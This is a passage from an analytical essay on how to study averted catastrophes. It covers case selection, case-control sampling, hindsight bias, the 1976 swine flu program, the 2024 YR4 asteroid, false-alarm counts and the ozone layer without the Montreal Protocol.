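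AI Impacts chose its cases without regard to how they ended, which makes its list more useful than a collection of successes or of failures. It includes Katrina, Fukushima, Y2K and *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book whose predictions of mass famine proved wrong. But friends and bounty hunters suggest cases they have heard of, so a danger that somebody quietly fixed in the 1950s was unlikely to come up. The scores are also rough. Korzekwa gave a high and a low estimate for each case, and the high one was on average 80% above the low one. At their high estimates, more than half of the cases would have scored higher than Szilárd's.

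### Which failures belong in the comparison?

A researcher who adds failures to a set of successes has to decide which failures count. The United States had no revolution in 1900, but it would be an odd case to use in studying the causes of revolution. In *The Possibility Principle* (2004), James Mahoney and Gary Goertz advise researchers to use a negative case, one where the outcome did not occur, only if the outcome was possible there.

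In a study of successful disaster prevention, a case qualifies only if the danger was real and people had some way to stop it. A volcanic eruption doesn't qualify because nobody can stop one, but the deaths from an eruption may qualify if there was time to evacuate.

Successes need a similar check. Suppose a researcher adds 20 false alarms to World A, each with a prominent scientist campaigning for action, and counts them as successes because people acted and no disaster came. The success rate with an advocate rises from 9 in 36 (25%) to 29 in 56 (52%), while the rate without one stays at 25%. Advocates then seem to double the chance of success, even though they have no effect in World A.

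The rule leaves researchers to decide how strong a cause must be before the outcome counts as possible. *Negative Case Selection*, an appendix to a study of government intervention, describes an attempt to apply the rule to causes that vary by degree, and argues that any choice of cutoff is open to dispute. Setting the cutoff at the median, and then at the average, excluded only a negligible number of cases. The study instead drew four negative cases at random from those where intervention had looked most likely.

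Researchers who study averted disasters could rank failures by how preventable they looked at the time, then draw cases at random from the top of the list. They would have to base the ranking on documents from before each disaster, because someone who knows that a dam burst will easily find a moment when an engineer could have saved it.

### Sampling by outcome on purpose

There may still be far more failures than anyone can study in detail. Researchers who study war face a similar problem, because nearly all pairs of countries are at peace nearly all the time. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) uses a dataset covering every pair of countries in each year since World War II. Of its 303,814 entries, 1,042, or 0.34%, are pairs at war. Many of the others are pairs like Burkina Faso and St. Lucia, which have little to do with each other.

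King and Zeng recommend collecting all the wars and a random sample of the peaceful pairs of countries. They say that collecting more than about two to five peaceful pairs per war usually adds little. Epidemiologists use this approach, called a case-control design, to study rare diseases. King co-wrote the textbook that had warned against studying only cases with the same outcome. Case-control sampling also selects on the outcome, but it includes cases of both kinds and corrects for the proportions in which they were sampled.

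The correction is simple. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, treats the logarithm of the odds as a constant plus an amount for each suspected cause. Sampling by outcome distorts only the constant, and researchers can correct it by subtracting

ln[((1 − τ) ÷ τ) × (ȳ ÷ (1 − ȳ))]

where τ is the share of events in the whole population and ȳ is their share in the sample.

In World B, 9 of 10 successes and 3 of 30 failures had an advocate. A researcher who samples all 10 successes and 10 randomly chosen failures will find, on average, 9 successes and 1 failure with an advocate, so the odds of success with an advocate appear to be 9 to 1, or 90%. But successes make up half of the sample and only a quarter of the population. The correction subtracts ln 3 from the log odds, which divides the odds by 3 and gives 3 to 1, or 75%, the true rate.

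This requires knowing τ. King and Zeng can calculate it for war because countries are easy to count and historians have lists of wars. Nobody knows it for prevented catastrophes. If only 5% of dangers were prevented, the same sample would mean a 32% chance of success with an advocate, and if half were prevented, it would mean 90%. But the odds of success in the sample are 81 times as high with an advocate as without one, and this ratio stays the same whatever τ is. A case-control study could therefore show that a condition is associated with success without showing how likely success is.

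King and Zeng warn against drawing the cases and the comparison group from different populations. In their example, a study compares all the liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. The patients differ from the sample in more than their health, because they also went to a doctor and got the right tests. King and Zeng suggest taking the comparison group from people who had the same tests and turned out not to have cancer.

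Histories of prevention could easily go wrong in the same way. Biographers write about scientists who won, so advocates who succeeded are easy to find, while those who failed may be recorded only in letters. If a researcher took successes from popular books and failures from accident reports, advocates would seem to matter even if they didn't. It would be better to take both from the same source, such as the hazards one scientific body reviewed over a certain period.

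### One hundred risks drawn at random

With a complete list of cases, researchers can draw a random sample and estimate the rates directly. A team including Jonathan Wiener and Brendon Swedlow did this to settle an argument about whether Europe regulates risks more cautiously than the United States.

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) note in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* that some commentators saw Europeans as risk-averse and Americans as optimistic about new technology, while others thought the more legalistic American system was more cautious. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel used detailed histories of well-known cases to argue that Europe had replaced the United States as the stricter regulator. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, American rules on matters such as pesticides, car emissions and new drugs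 were likely to be stricter until about 1990, after which European rules were likely to be.

To find out whether those cases were typical, the team searched the American and European literature on risk and compiled a list of 2,878 risks to health, safety and the environment. *Theorizing and Generalizing about Risk Assessment and Regulation* (2009), by Swedlow and others, describes how researchers could use the list. The team drew 100 risks from it at random and scored how strictly and how early each side had regulated them between 1970 and 2004. The results appeared in *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), which Wiener edited with three colleagues.

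*Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) compares the results with Vogel's. Most commonly, in about a third of the sample, Europe and the United States had been equally cautious throughout. In about another fifth, one side had been more cautious throughout, Europe about as often as the United States. The two sides traded places as Vogel described in only five of the 100 risks. Because the sample was random, its margin of error can be estimated. Five in 100 suggests a true share of roughly 2% to 11%, so chance can't explain the gap between the sample and Vogel's account.

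Vogel's histories were mostly accurate, but he was wrong to assume that his cases were typical. The 2011 book also includes case studies, and where both books covered the same risk, they usually reached the same conclusion, such as that Europe had been more cautious since 1990 about beef hormones and genetically modified food. The main exception was mad cow disease, on which Wiener's group thought the United States had been stricter.

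Vogel replied that he had meant only important risks that businesses cause. Wiener and colleagues then judged that businesses had caused at least 80 of the 100 risks in their sample. All five reversals were among those 80, which raises the share only to 6%. The team also pointed out that the United States has been stricter since 1990 on tobacco and fine-particle air pollution, which do enormous harm to health.

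The importance objection is serious for anyone interested in catastrophes, though. Random sampling gives every risk on the list the same chance of selection, however much harm it could do. A few very large dangers could matter more than all the rest, and a sample of 100 might easily miss them.

The scores also cover only the official rules. Wiener and colleagues did not measure, across the whole sample, whether anyone enforced those rules or whether the rules prevented harm. The study is good evidence about how often governments regulate cautiously, but it doesn't give a success rate for prevention.

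### A list of catastrophic dangers

To sample catastrophic dangers, researchers need a sampling frame, a list of everything they might draw. The list of 2,878 risks would be of limited use. If 20 of them could cause a catastrophe, a random sample of 100 would include fewer than one of those 20 on average, and about half of such samples would include none. Researchers would do better to identify the catastrophic dangers first and study them all.

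Researchers would have to add each danger to the list when somebody first warned of it, under a rule fixed in advance, such as including every hazard that a national scientific academy said could kill a million people. Deciding which dangers are catastrophic after seeing what happened would bring the original bias back, because a danger that people prevented tends to look smaller afterwards. Researchers would then follow each danger, whether or not anyone acted on it. The list would include false alarms, which other authors have cataloged separately, and cases where people gave up a technology without much fuss.

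Whoever compiles the list would also need to decide what counts as one danger. If the risk of nuclear war since 1945 counts as one, it is a single case that isn't over yet. If every international crisis counts separately, the crises form a long series of successes and could outnumber everything else on the list.

Even a narrow list can be hard to complete. Nuclear weapons programs are expensive, and historians and intelligence agencies have studied them closely. Yet Maas can only estimate that states have undertaken or considered roughly 31 to 38 of them. He says that states abandoned most of these programs, which is a better record than the public, remembering failed arms control, would expect. A count of biological weapons programs or dangerous laboratory work would be less reliable because both are much easier to hide.

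Other gaps would remain even if every government opened its archives. A disaster bad enough to leave no observers would never appear in anyone's records. A list of warnings also leaves out dangers that nobody has noticed. The European Environment Agency's editors point out that before 1974 people did not know an ozone hole was possible. If the world's best scientists had listed every known danger in 1970, they would have left out CFCs.

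## How can we tell afterwards whether the danger was real?

A list of past dangers is only useful if its compilers can separate real dangers from false alarms. They usually have to do this when they already know that no disaster came, and this knowledge affects their judgment.

### Hindsight bias in the laboratory

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published three experiments on hindsight, later reprinted in a medical journal as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave Israeli students short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students weren't told the outcome. The others read one extra sentence giving an outcome, which Fischhoff varied among students to include a British victory, a Gurkha victory and a stalemate. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome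 had been, given the facts in the passage.

Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed it had happened gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, which never happened, the averages were 21% among students who didn't know the result and 38% among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. In all 24 comparisons of this kind that Fischhoff made, across four events, students who believed an outcome had occurred rated it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Their belief also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution from early defeats.

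In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points higher than students who hadn't been told. In the third, students guessed the answers of other students who didn't know the result, and those who had been told an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher. So people can't easily set aside what they know, and they assume that others foresaw the outcome too.

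Fischhoff also describes a study in which people made predictions about President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't. We should expect the second error after a prevented catastrophe. Someone who once gave a disaster a 30% chance may later remember thinking it very unlikely.

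Later attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) and found a fairly large effect, with an average gap between the groups of 0.60 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers vary). Seda and colleagues repeated it with 431 Brazilians in *Hindsight Bias* (2025) and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the gap was 0.12 standard deviations. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists another failure from 2024, but its description is so similar to the Brazilian study that it may be the same one.

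Reviews of the wider research suggest hindsight bias exists but is usually modest. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average gap of 0.39 standard deviations. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which is about the same size. They estimated that the bias would change the decisions of between none and about a quarter of people, depending on the task and what people learned about the outcome.

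Some of the shift may be reasonable, as the philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*. He gives the example of a juror who must decide how dangerous a stretch of railroad looked before a train derailed there. If the juror isn't sure how to read the evidence, the derailment is a reason to think it pointed to more danger than she would otherwise have guessed. Likewise, a year without a disaster is some evidence that the earlier signs of danger were weaker than they seemed.

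Hedden's argument implies that the right correction for hindsight bias still gives the outcome some weight. It is still wrong to misremember one's own predictions, or to blame people for failing to use information they didn't have. Telling people about the bias does little to reduce it, so the best protection is estimates that people wrote down before the event.

### Three verdicts on the same quiet

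An imaginary danger, a real but unlikely danger that never struck, and a real danger that people removed all look alike afterwards. In all three cases, people tend to conclude that there was nothing to worry about, and they still disagree about which case describes the year-2000 problem.

The difference affects how people should respond to the next warning. If the danger never existed, it makes sense to trust those who raised the alarm a little less. If it was real but unlikely, they may have been exactly right. If people removed the danger, they should probably do something similar again.

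Suppose a scientist warns of five independent dangers, meaning that whether one happens has no effect on the others. She correctly gives each a 10% chance, and nobody acts to prevent them. The chance that none of the disasters happens is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 59%. So even though her forecasts are accurate, anyone who called her an alarmist will probably seem to have been right.

Bayes' rule shows how much an observer should learn from this. Suppose he starts out thinking that a danger is as likely to be real as imaginary, and that if it is real, the chance of disaster is 10%. If nobody acts and nothing happens, the probability that the danger was real falls only from 50% to 47%. If he thinks the five dangers are either all real or all imaginary, five outcomes without a disaster lower the probability that they were real to 37%. If the scientist had instead claimed that disaster was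 90% likely, a single outcome without one would lower the probability to 9%.

If people acted, and their action was certain to work on a real danger, the absence of a catastrophe is no evidence of whether the danger was real, because there would have been no catastrophe either way. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as laboratory tests of the hazard or places where people did nothing.

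### An asteroid that was never going to hit

On December 27, 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid between 40 and 90 meters wide, large enough to devastate a city. Astronomers named it 2024 YR4 and calculated that it had a small chance of hitting Earth on December 22, 2032. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the estimate rose to 2.3% and then, on February 18, to 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day, to 0.28% the day after that, and within days to 0.004%.

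*Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (European Space Agency, 2025) says that the probability of an impact often rises before dropping to zero, for a simple geometric reason. This pattern does not by itself show that NASA made a mistake and then corrected it.

At first, astronomers know an asteroid's orbit only roughly. Its possible positions on the day it could hit Earth might form a strip 100 times as wide as Earth, with Earth inside it. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1 in 100. If more observations shrink the strip to 33 Earth-widths and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 1 in 33, or about 3%, even though nothing about the asteroid has changed. When the strip then shrinks to 10 Earth-widths, there is a 30% chance that Earth is still inside, which raises the chance of a hit to 10%, and a 70% chance that Earth is outside, which lowers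 it to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, these two results still average 3%.

If astronomers' estimates are accurate, about 97 of every 100 asteroids whose estimated chance of hitting Earth reaches 3% will miss. A miss therefore does not make a 3% forecast wrong, and a long series of such misses would be a sign that the method works. According to Michigan Public's *The odds of a 'city-killer' asteroid hitting Earth have fallen to zero* (2025), astronomers had said that a miss was the most likely outcome for that asteroid.

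In one sense the danger never existed, because the asteroid was already on a path that would miss Earth. The 3% estimate reflected what astronomers knew about its orbit, and they were right to report it. A warning that it would hit would have been a false alarm, but nobody responsible gave one.

Astronomers also had time to wait, because the possible impact was almost eight years away and a few more nights of observation took little effort. The Moon still had a 4% chance of being hit when the asteroid faded from view in 2025, and they could wait to resolve that as well. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports that James Webb Space Telescope observations in February 2026 ruled out that impact too. People deciding whether to act against a new disease or chemical rarely get evidence that fast or that clear.

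### Mazur's 31 warnings

Most past warnings can't be checked by calculation, so someone has to judge whether the danger was real. Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, tried this for *True Warnings and False Alarms*, his book on fears about the health risks of technology. He took 31 public controversies in the United States between 1948 and 1971 from a list that the researcher Edward Lawless published in 1977. He chose old cases because scientists had since had a generation to learn more about them. By his count, 18 of the warnings were about real threats to health and 13 were not.

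Mazur then looked for signs that people could have used at the time to tell the two groups apart. The best sign was the source. Warnings that began as ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news wasn't already full of health scares. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book in Resources, Mazur found that heavily promoted warnings were no more or less likely to be true than others.

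These signs are useful because a reader could have checked them when the warning first appeared, but they are only rough guides. The reviewer points out that Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* (1962) warned about DDT and other pesticides, failed both tests. She was writing as a journalist and citizen, and her readers had just been through a false scare about a weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects.

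The sample is also small. Even if Mazur had drawn the 31 cases at random, 13 false alarms would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 59%. He couldn't draw at random, because his cases came from Lawless's list of controversies. Warnings that regulators quickly accepted, or that other scientists quietly disproved, might never have become controversies.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

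Some critics of the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that governments should act on a serious danger before they have proof of it, say that it leads to much needless regulation. When the European Environment Agency was preparing its 2001 collection of late lessons, the editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones.

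Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, went looking for them instead. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm or as over-regulation. Mazur's book was one of four works that supplied most of them. A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if it met two conditions:

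- Regulators suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label.
- Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk.

Only four of the 88 cases qualified as false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume of late lessons, Hansen and Tickner classify about a third of the rest as real risks. For example, critics had said that acid rain did little harm to American forests, but a federal research program found damage to high-altitude spruce and fir. Hansen and Tickner thought the evidence was still unsettled for another third, such as cancer from long-term use of mobile phones.

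The others failed for various reasons. Many parents feared that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism. Large studies found no link, but no government had restricted the vaccine, so there was no regulation to call unnecessary. In other cases the critics had considered only one of several risks, or had confused a false alarm with a trade-off. Nitrites in bacon can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning. Hansen and Tickner consider it sensible that American regulators cut the permitted amount rather than banning nitrites.

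Mazur found that 42% of the warnings he studied were false, while Hansen and Tickner accepted fewer than 5% of those they studied as false alarms. Most of the gap comes from their different definitions of a false alarm.

| | Mazur | Hansen and Tickner |
|---|---|---|
| Where the cases came from | Public controversies over technology | Claims of false alarm or over-regulation |
| What made a case false | The threat to health was not real | Regulators acted, and later evidence gave high confidence that the risk was absent |
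| Alarms that led to no regulation | Could count as false | Never counted |
| Cases with unsettled evidence | None | About a third, not counted as false |
| Result | 13 of 31 false | 4 of 88 false |

Mazur classified every alarm as either true or false. Hansen and Tickner called an alarm false only when there was strong evidence of safety, and safety is hard to prove. They note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

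### Why 4 in 88 is not a false-alarm rate

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with ignored dangers, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution. Their figures can't support this. A false-alarm rate for precaution would be the share of all precautionary measures that proved unnecessary. The 88 cases are the ones critics had complained about, so 4 in 88 is how often those critics were right by Hansen and Tickner's standard.

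The true rate could be higher or lower. If governments took 1,000 precautionary measures and only those four were unnecessary, the rate would be 0.4%. But there may be many unnecessary rules that nobody criticized. If half of the unsettled cases eventually proved to be false alarms that regulators had acted on, the count would rise from 4 to about 19 out of 88. We also can't compare the four with the ignored warnings in the European Environment Agency's collections, because editors chose those warnings for being ignored. Critics who cite past false alarms to discredit a present warning have the same problem, since a list of false alarms doesn't include the warnings that came true.

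In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) welcomed the idea of checking precaution against its record but objected to the team's method. He argued that they had labeled highly uncertain risks as "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm. For instance, he said they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and had treated disputed statistical associations as proven causes. With criteria like these, he wrote, even a nonexistent risk could count as real, which might explain why they found so few false positives.

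Hansen and Tickner kept the total at four in their later chapter. The acid rain example rests on observed damage to forests, which partly answers Cox's criticism. His criticism also weakens the "real risks" category more than the count of four. If the evidence for a risk is weak, the case should move to the unsettled group. It becomes a false positive only if there is good evidence that the risk was absent. But if Cox is right, nobody can say that a third of the critics' examples were real dangers.

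The four cases themselves (saccharin, food irradiation, a corn disease and the 1976 swine flu) have a different problem. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, after it caused bladder cancer in rats. Later research showed that it did so through a process that doesn't occur in people. The saccharin warning was a false alarm in the strict sense, and judging by the evidence Hansen and Tickner cite, the Food and Drug Administration's reluctance to allow irradiated food was too.

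In the corn case, by contrast, nobody showed that the danger had been imaginary. Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, destroyed about 15% of the American crop in 1970. The Department of Agriculture expected it to return and had farmers plant more corn in 1971, but the blight did not come back in force. It may have been a real risk that didn't materialize. Hansen and Tickner's reason for including the swine flu program has the same weakness. They say the program appears to have been unnecessary because the feared outbreak never occurred.

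### Judging the response by what people could have known

Christoph Meyer, a political scientist at King's College London, suggests judging the response instead. In his view, governments under-react when they fail to act early or decisively enough given the knowledge and means available to them. They over-react when they act against an exaggerated or illusory threat, or when they could realistically have dealt with a real one at much lower cost or risk. He considers whether officials assessed the threat accurately and whether their response was proportionate and well timed. He counts a mistake as a failure only if people could have avoided it at the time.

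By this standard, governments can over-react even to a real danger. In April 2010 a volcano in Iceland sent ash over northern Europe. Ash can stop a jet engine, and aviation authorities followed long-standing guidance to avoid it at any concentration. Within three days flights had fallen by more than 80%. The shutdown affected 10 million passengers and cost the industry over $1.7 billion. As the costs mounted, the authorities began measuring how much ash was in the air and let planes fly where there was little.

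Meyer studied three over-reactions and three under-reactions. Besides the ash cloud, the over-reactions were the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic. He writes that the World Health Organization correctly predicted how far the virus would spread but was slow to recognize that it was no deadlier than ordinary flu. The under-reactions were to the terrorist threat before September 11, 2001, the risks that led to the 2008 financial crisis, and the danger of Russian aggression against Ukraine.

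He found the same three causes on both sides. First, officials applied the lessons of a recent crisis to a different threat. Before 2008, for example, American central bankers felt confident because they had coped well when technology shares collapsed a few years earlier. Before 2009, flu experts had been preparing for a much deadlier bird flu. Second, responsibility lay with an organization that specialized in one kind of risk, or with no organization because the threat fell between the remits of several. Third, senior people already had strong reasons to want a particular answer.

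This is a good reason to be wary of lessons from a single famous case, since a vivid success can lead to under-reaction the next time, and a vivid failure can lead to over-reaction. But Meyer chose cases that had attracted attention as possible fiascos, so in none of the six did a government respond well. The same three causes might be just as common when governments do respond well. He presents them as hypotheses for others to test.

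Meyer's standard also doesn't remove hindsight bias, because whoever decides what officials could have known already knows what happened. Fischhoff's second experiment asked people to make almost exactly this judgment, and on average they did it badly. Meyer is aware of the problem, and mentions supposedly clear early warnings of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda that turned out, when researchers read them closely, to be vague or to come from doubtful sources.

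### The swine flu decision of 1976

The 1976 swine flu program is a good case for testing Meyer's standard because there are detailed records of what officials knew and when. The soldier who died at Fort Dix after a forced march was one of twelve who had fallen ill there in late January. Their virus resembled the 1918 strain, which had killed 40 to 50 million people.

As Hansen and Tickner recount, experts had several reasons to expect an epidemic. New flu strains often appeared at low levels late in one season and returned in force the next. According to one theory, major epidemics came every eleven years, and there had been epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968. According to another, deadly strains came back after 60 or 70 years. And no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.

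Some of this evidence was weaker than it sounded. The eleven-year theory rested on three dates, and the next in the series would have been 1979. The claim about new strains rested on very few cases, and selection bias affected which cases were known. A new strain that infected a few hundred people and died out would normally have gone unnoticed, so the strains scientists knew about were mostly the ones that had caused epidemics. Doctors spotted the Fort Dix virus only because they were testing soldiers there.

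In March, the committee that advised the Center for Disease Control (CDC) on vaccines met to discuss what to do. Most members wanted to produce the vaccine and start using it as soon as possible. One suggested making it but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, because he was uneasy about injecting 200 million people with a foreign substance. The committee never seriously debated his idea. Some experts say that the CDC's director, David Sencer, and a few others talked about it during a break and decided it would take too long to get the vaccine to people once an outbreak began.

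They had recent experience to support this view. In 1957 the flu had arrived early, and doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before it was widespread. In 1968 scientists recognized the new strain too late for the vaccine to be much use. Sencer set out four options in a memorandum, from leaving the matter to drug companies to a program run entirely by the federal government. He recommended that the government buy enough vaccine for everyone and let the states organize the vaccinations. President Ford agreed and announced the program on March 24.

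The vaccine would cost about $135 million. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the economy $3.9 billion, and the 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 and cost $7 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of the economic loss, the program would have paid for itself, ignoring inflation, at a probability above 7% for a pandemic like the one in 1968, or above 4% for one like 1957. Counting the lives saved would lower these thresholds, and counting any harm from the vaccine would raise them. A pandemic like the one in 1918 would have justified the expense at a far smaller probability.

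So the decision to produce the vaccine is hard to fault, even though no pandemic came. The decision to give it to everyone without waiting is more doubtful. By September, winter had ended in the Southern Hemisphere and nobody had found an outbreak of the virus outside Fort Dix, but the vaccinations still began on October 1.

Vaccinations stopped on December 16, after the reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine had caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 among the more than 40 million who received it. About 30 vaccinated people with the syndrome died, though some would probably have developed it anyway. The vaccine would have prevented many more deaths than it caused in a pandemic that killed tens of thousands, but no pandemic came, so no benefit offset the harm.

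All three of Meyer's causes seem to have played a part. Officials remembered that the vaccine had come too late in 1957 and 1968, and were determined not to be late again. The people assessing the threat worked in public health and specialized in preventing epidemics. Several critics later attributed the lack of debate about storing the vaccine to Sencer's eagerness to act.

The best-known history of the affair is *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) by Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician. Joseph Califano, the next administration's health secretary, had asked them what he could learn from it. They thought the experts had been too confident in theories based on thin evidence, and that some had seen the crisis as a chance to promote goals they already had, such as showing the value of preventive medicine. In their view, health officials had also been so keen to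 make politicians do the right thing that they left the politicians little choice. They also thought that nobody had asked enough questions about the science or whether the program could work in practice, and that officials had given too little thought to the press and to the CDC's long-term reputation.

Neustadt and Fineberg describe how the uncertainty disappeared as the warning moved up through the government. The experts thought a pandemic was possible, but David Mathews, Califano's predecessor, told the White House budget office that there would be a major epidemic that fall and that it was projected to kill a million Americans.

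Their most useful criticism is that officials decided more than they had to in March. Making the vaccine and using it were separate decisions, and the second could have waited until summer. Officials also never said what evidence would lead them to change course, so when months passed without another outbreak, they had no agreed point at which to reconsider.

Sencer defended the program in a 2006 article with his former colleague Donald Millar, arguing that when lives are at stake, it is better to over-react than to under-react. They have a point, because a government that waits for certainty about the flu will usually act too late. But their argument supports producing the vaccine more than it supports continuing with the original plan in October. Neustadt and Fineberg's criticism of that plan would hold even if a pandemic had arrived in November, because officials had never reviewed the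 plan and would have been right only by luck.

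## How much did the ozone treaty prevent?

The counterfactual is easier to work out for ozone than for the other five cases. Whether the treaty prevented a disaster depends on whether the danger was real, whether cutting emissions averted it, and whether the treaty caused the cuts. Atmospheric scientists have answered the first two questions about as well as anyone could hope. Economists still disagree about the third, which concerns the behavior of governments and companies.

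### The chemistry

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, gave the first warning in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. An ozone molecule has three oxygen atoms. A chlorine atom from a broken CFC molecule takes one of them, then loses it to a free oxygen atom, which leaves the chlorine able to react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way.

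Estimates of the damage varied a lot over the next decade. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences thought that steady emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. By 1984 its estimate had fallen to 2% to 4%, so the danger seemed to be shrinking just before the British team reported the Antarctic hole. The warning had identified the right chemicals but was wrong about where the worst damage would appear first, because chemists had overlooked reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the very cold air over the poles. These reactions turn chlorine from harmless compounds into destructive ones.

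In August and September 1987, NASA flew research aircraft from southern Chile into the ozone hole. The instruments showed that chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine reacts with ozone, rose steeply where ozone fell. Governments agreed on the treaty on September 16, before the scientists released these results.

Hindsight bias is less of a problem here than it was for swine flu, because the aircraft measurements and laboratory chemistry would mean the same thing whether or not governments had gone on to restrict CFCs.

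### The world avoided

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world without the restrictions to find out what they prevented. Researchers call this "world avoided" modelling.

The team assumed that production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3% a year. They entered the resulting amounts of these gases into a chemistry-climate model, a computer simulation that divides the atmosphere into boxes. For each box, the model calculates in short time steps how much sunlight the gases absorb, how warm the air becomes, where the winds carry the gases and how fast chemical reactions make or destroy ozone.

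These calculations affect one another. Ozone warms the upper atmosphere by absorbing sunlight, so losing ozone makes the air colder. Colder air lets more cloud particles form. These particles activate chlorine, which destroys more ozone. A model that held temperatures and winds fixed would omit this feedback.

In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The polar ozone holes last all year. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone holds steady until about 2053 and then falls to almost nothing within five years, because the air there has become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. Sunburning radiation at ground level more than doubles by 2060 in summer at northern latitudes such as those of Europe and the United States.

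The 67% figure depends heavily on the assumed growth. The table shows how small differences in growth compound from 1987. Its values come from simple arithmetic, not from the model.

| Growth per year after 1987 | Production in 2013 (1987 = 1) | Production in 2065 (1987 = 1) | Total produced by 2065, in years of 1987 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 78 |
| 1% | 1.3 | 2.2 | 118 |
| 3% | 2.2 | 10 | 310 |
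| 5% | 3.6 | 45 | 923 |

With 3% growth, manufacturers would make four times as much by 2065 as they would with no growth. If production grew more slowly, the sudden tropical collapse in the 2050s might come decades later, or never.

It is also unlikely that production would have kept growing for 80 years regardless of the consequences. People would have noticed the sunburn and the damaged crops, and governments would surely have acted by the 2030s, if not long before. The simulation shows what unlimited emissions would do, but the most likely alternative to the 1987 treaty was a later treaty or a mix of national bans, and the harm would then have been smaller than in the simulation.

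But the danger remains even if production stops growing, because some CFCs stay in the air for about a century. Suppose that each year the atmosphere removes 1% of a gas and emissions add 5% of today's amount. Even if emissions never rise, the gas will build up to five times its present level before removal matches emissions. Holding it at its present level would take an immediate 80% cut in emissions. In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that stabilizing CFCs would take a cut of about 85%. Some action was therefore necessary under any plausible forecast of growth.

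Estimates of what would have happened without the treaty depend less on the assumed growth rate when they cover a shorter period. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (Chipperfield et al., 2015) estimated that the Antarctic hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013 without the treaty. With 3% annual growth, total production from 1987 to 2013 would have been only about 50% higher than with no growth.

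Paul Newman has also given an estimate that assumes no growth. The 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles on September 18, and he said it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals were as abundant as at their peak in 2000, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). That difference of 10% to 19% is much less dramatic than the collapse in the 2050s, but it is much harder to dispute.

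### Looking for the fingerprint of recovery

A model of a world without controls isn't enough to show that the controls are why the real ozone layer is recovering. Researchers also need measurements of the ozone itself, which varies with the weather, so a single year is weak evidence of a trend. In 2025 the ozone missing from the hole peaked at 36.7 million tons, over a quarter less than the 1990–2010 average of 50.1 million, according to the WMO. In 2026 an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates the cold Antarctic air, prolonged the ozone loss and let the hole grow larger.

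In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by looking at the pattern of change instead of the size of the hole. Climate scientists had developed the method to identify the causes of global warming. It works because different causes change ozone by different amounts at each height and in each month.

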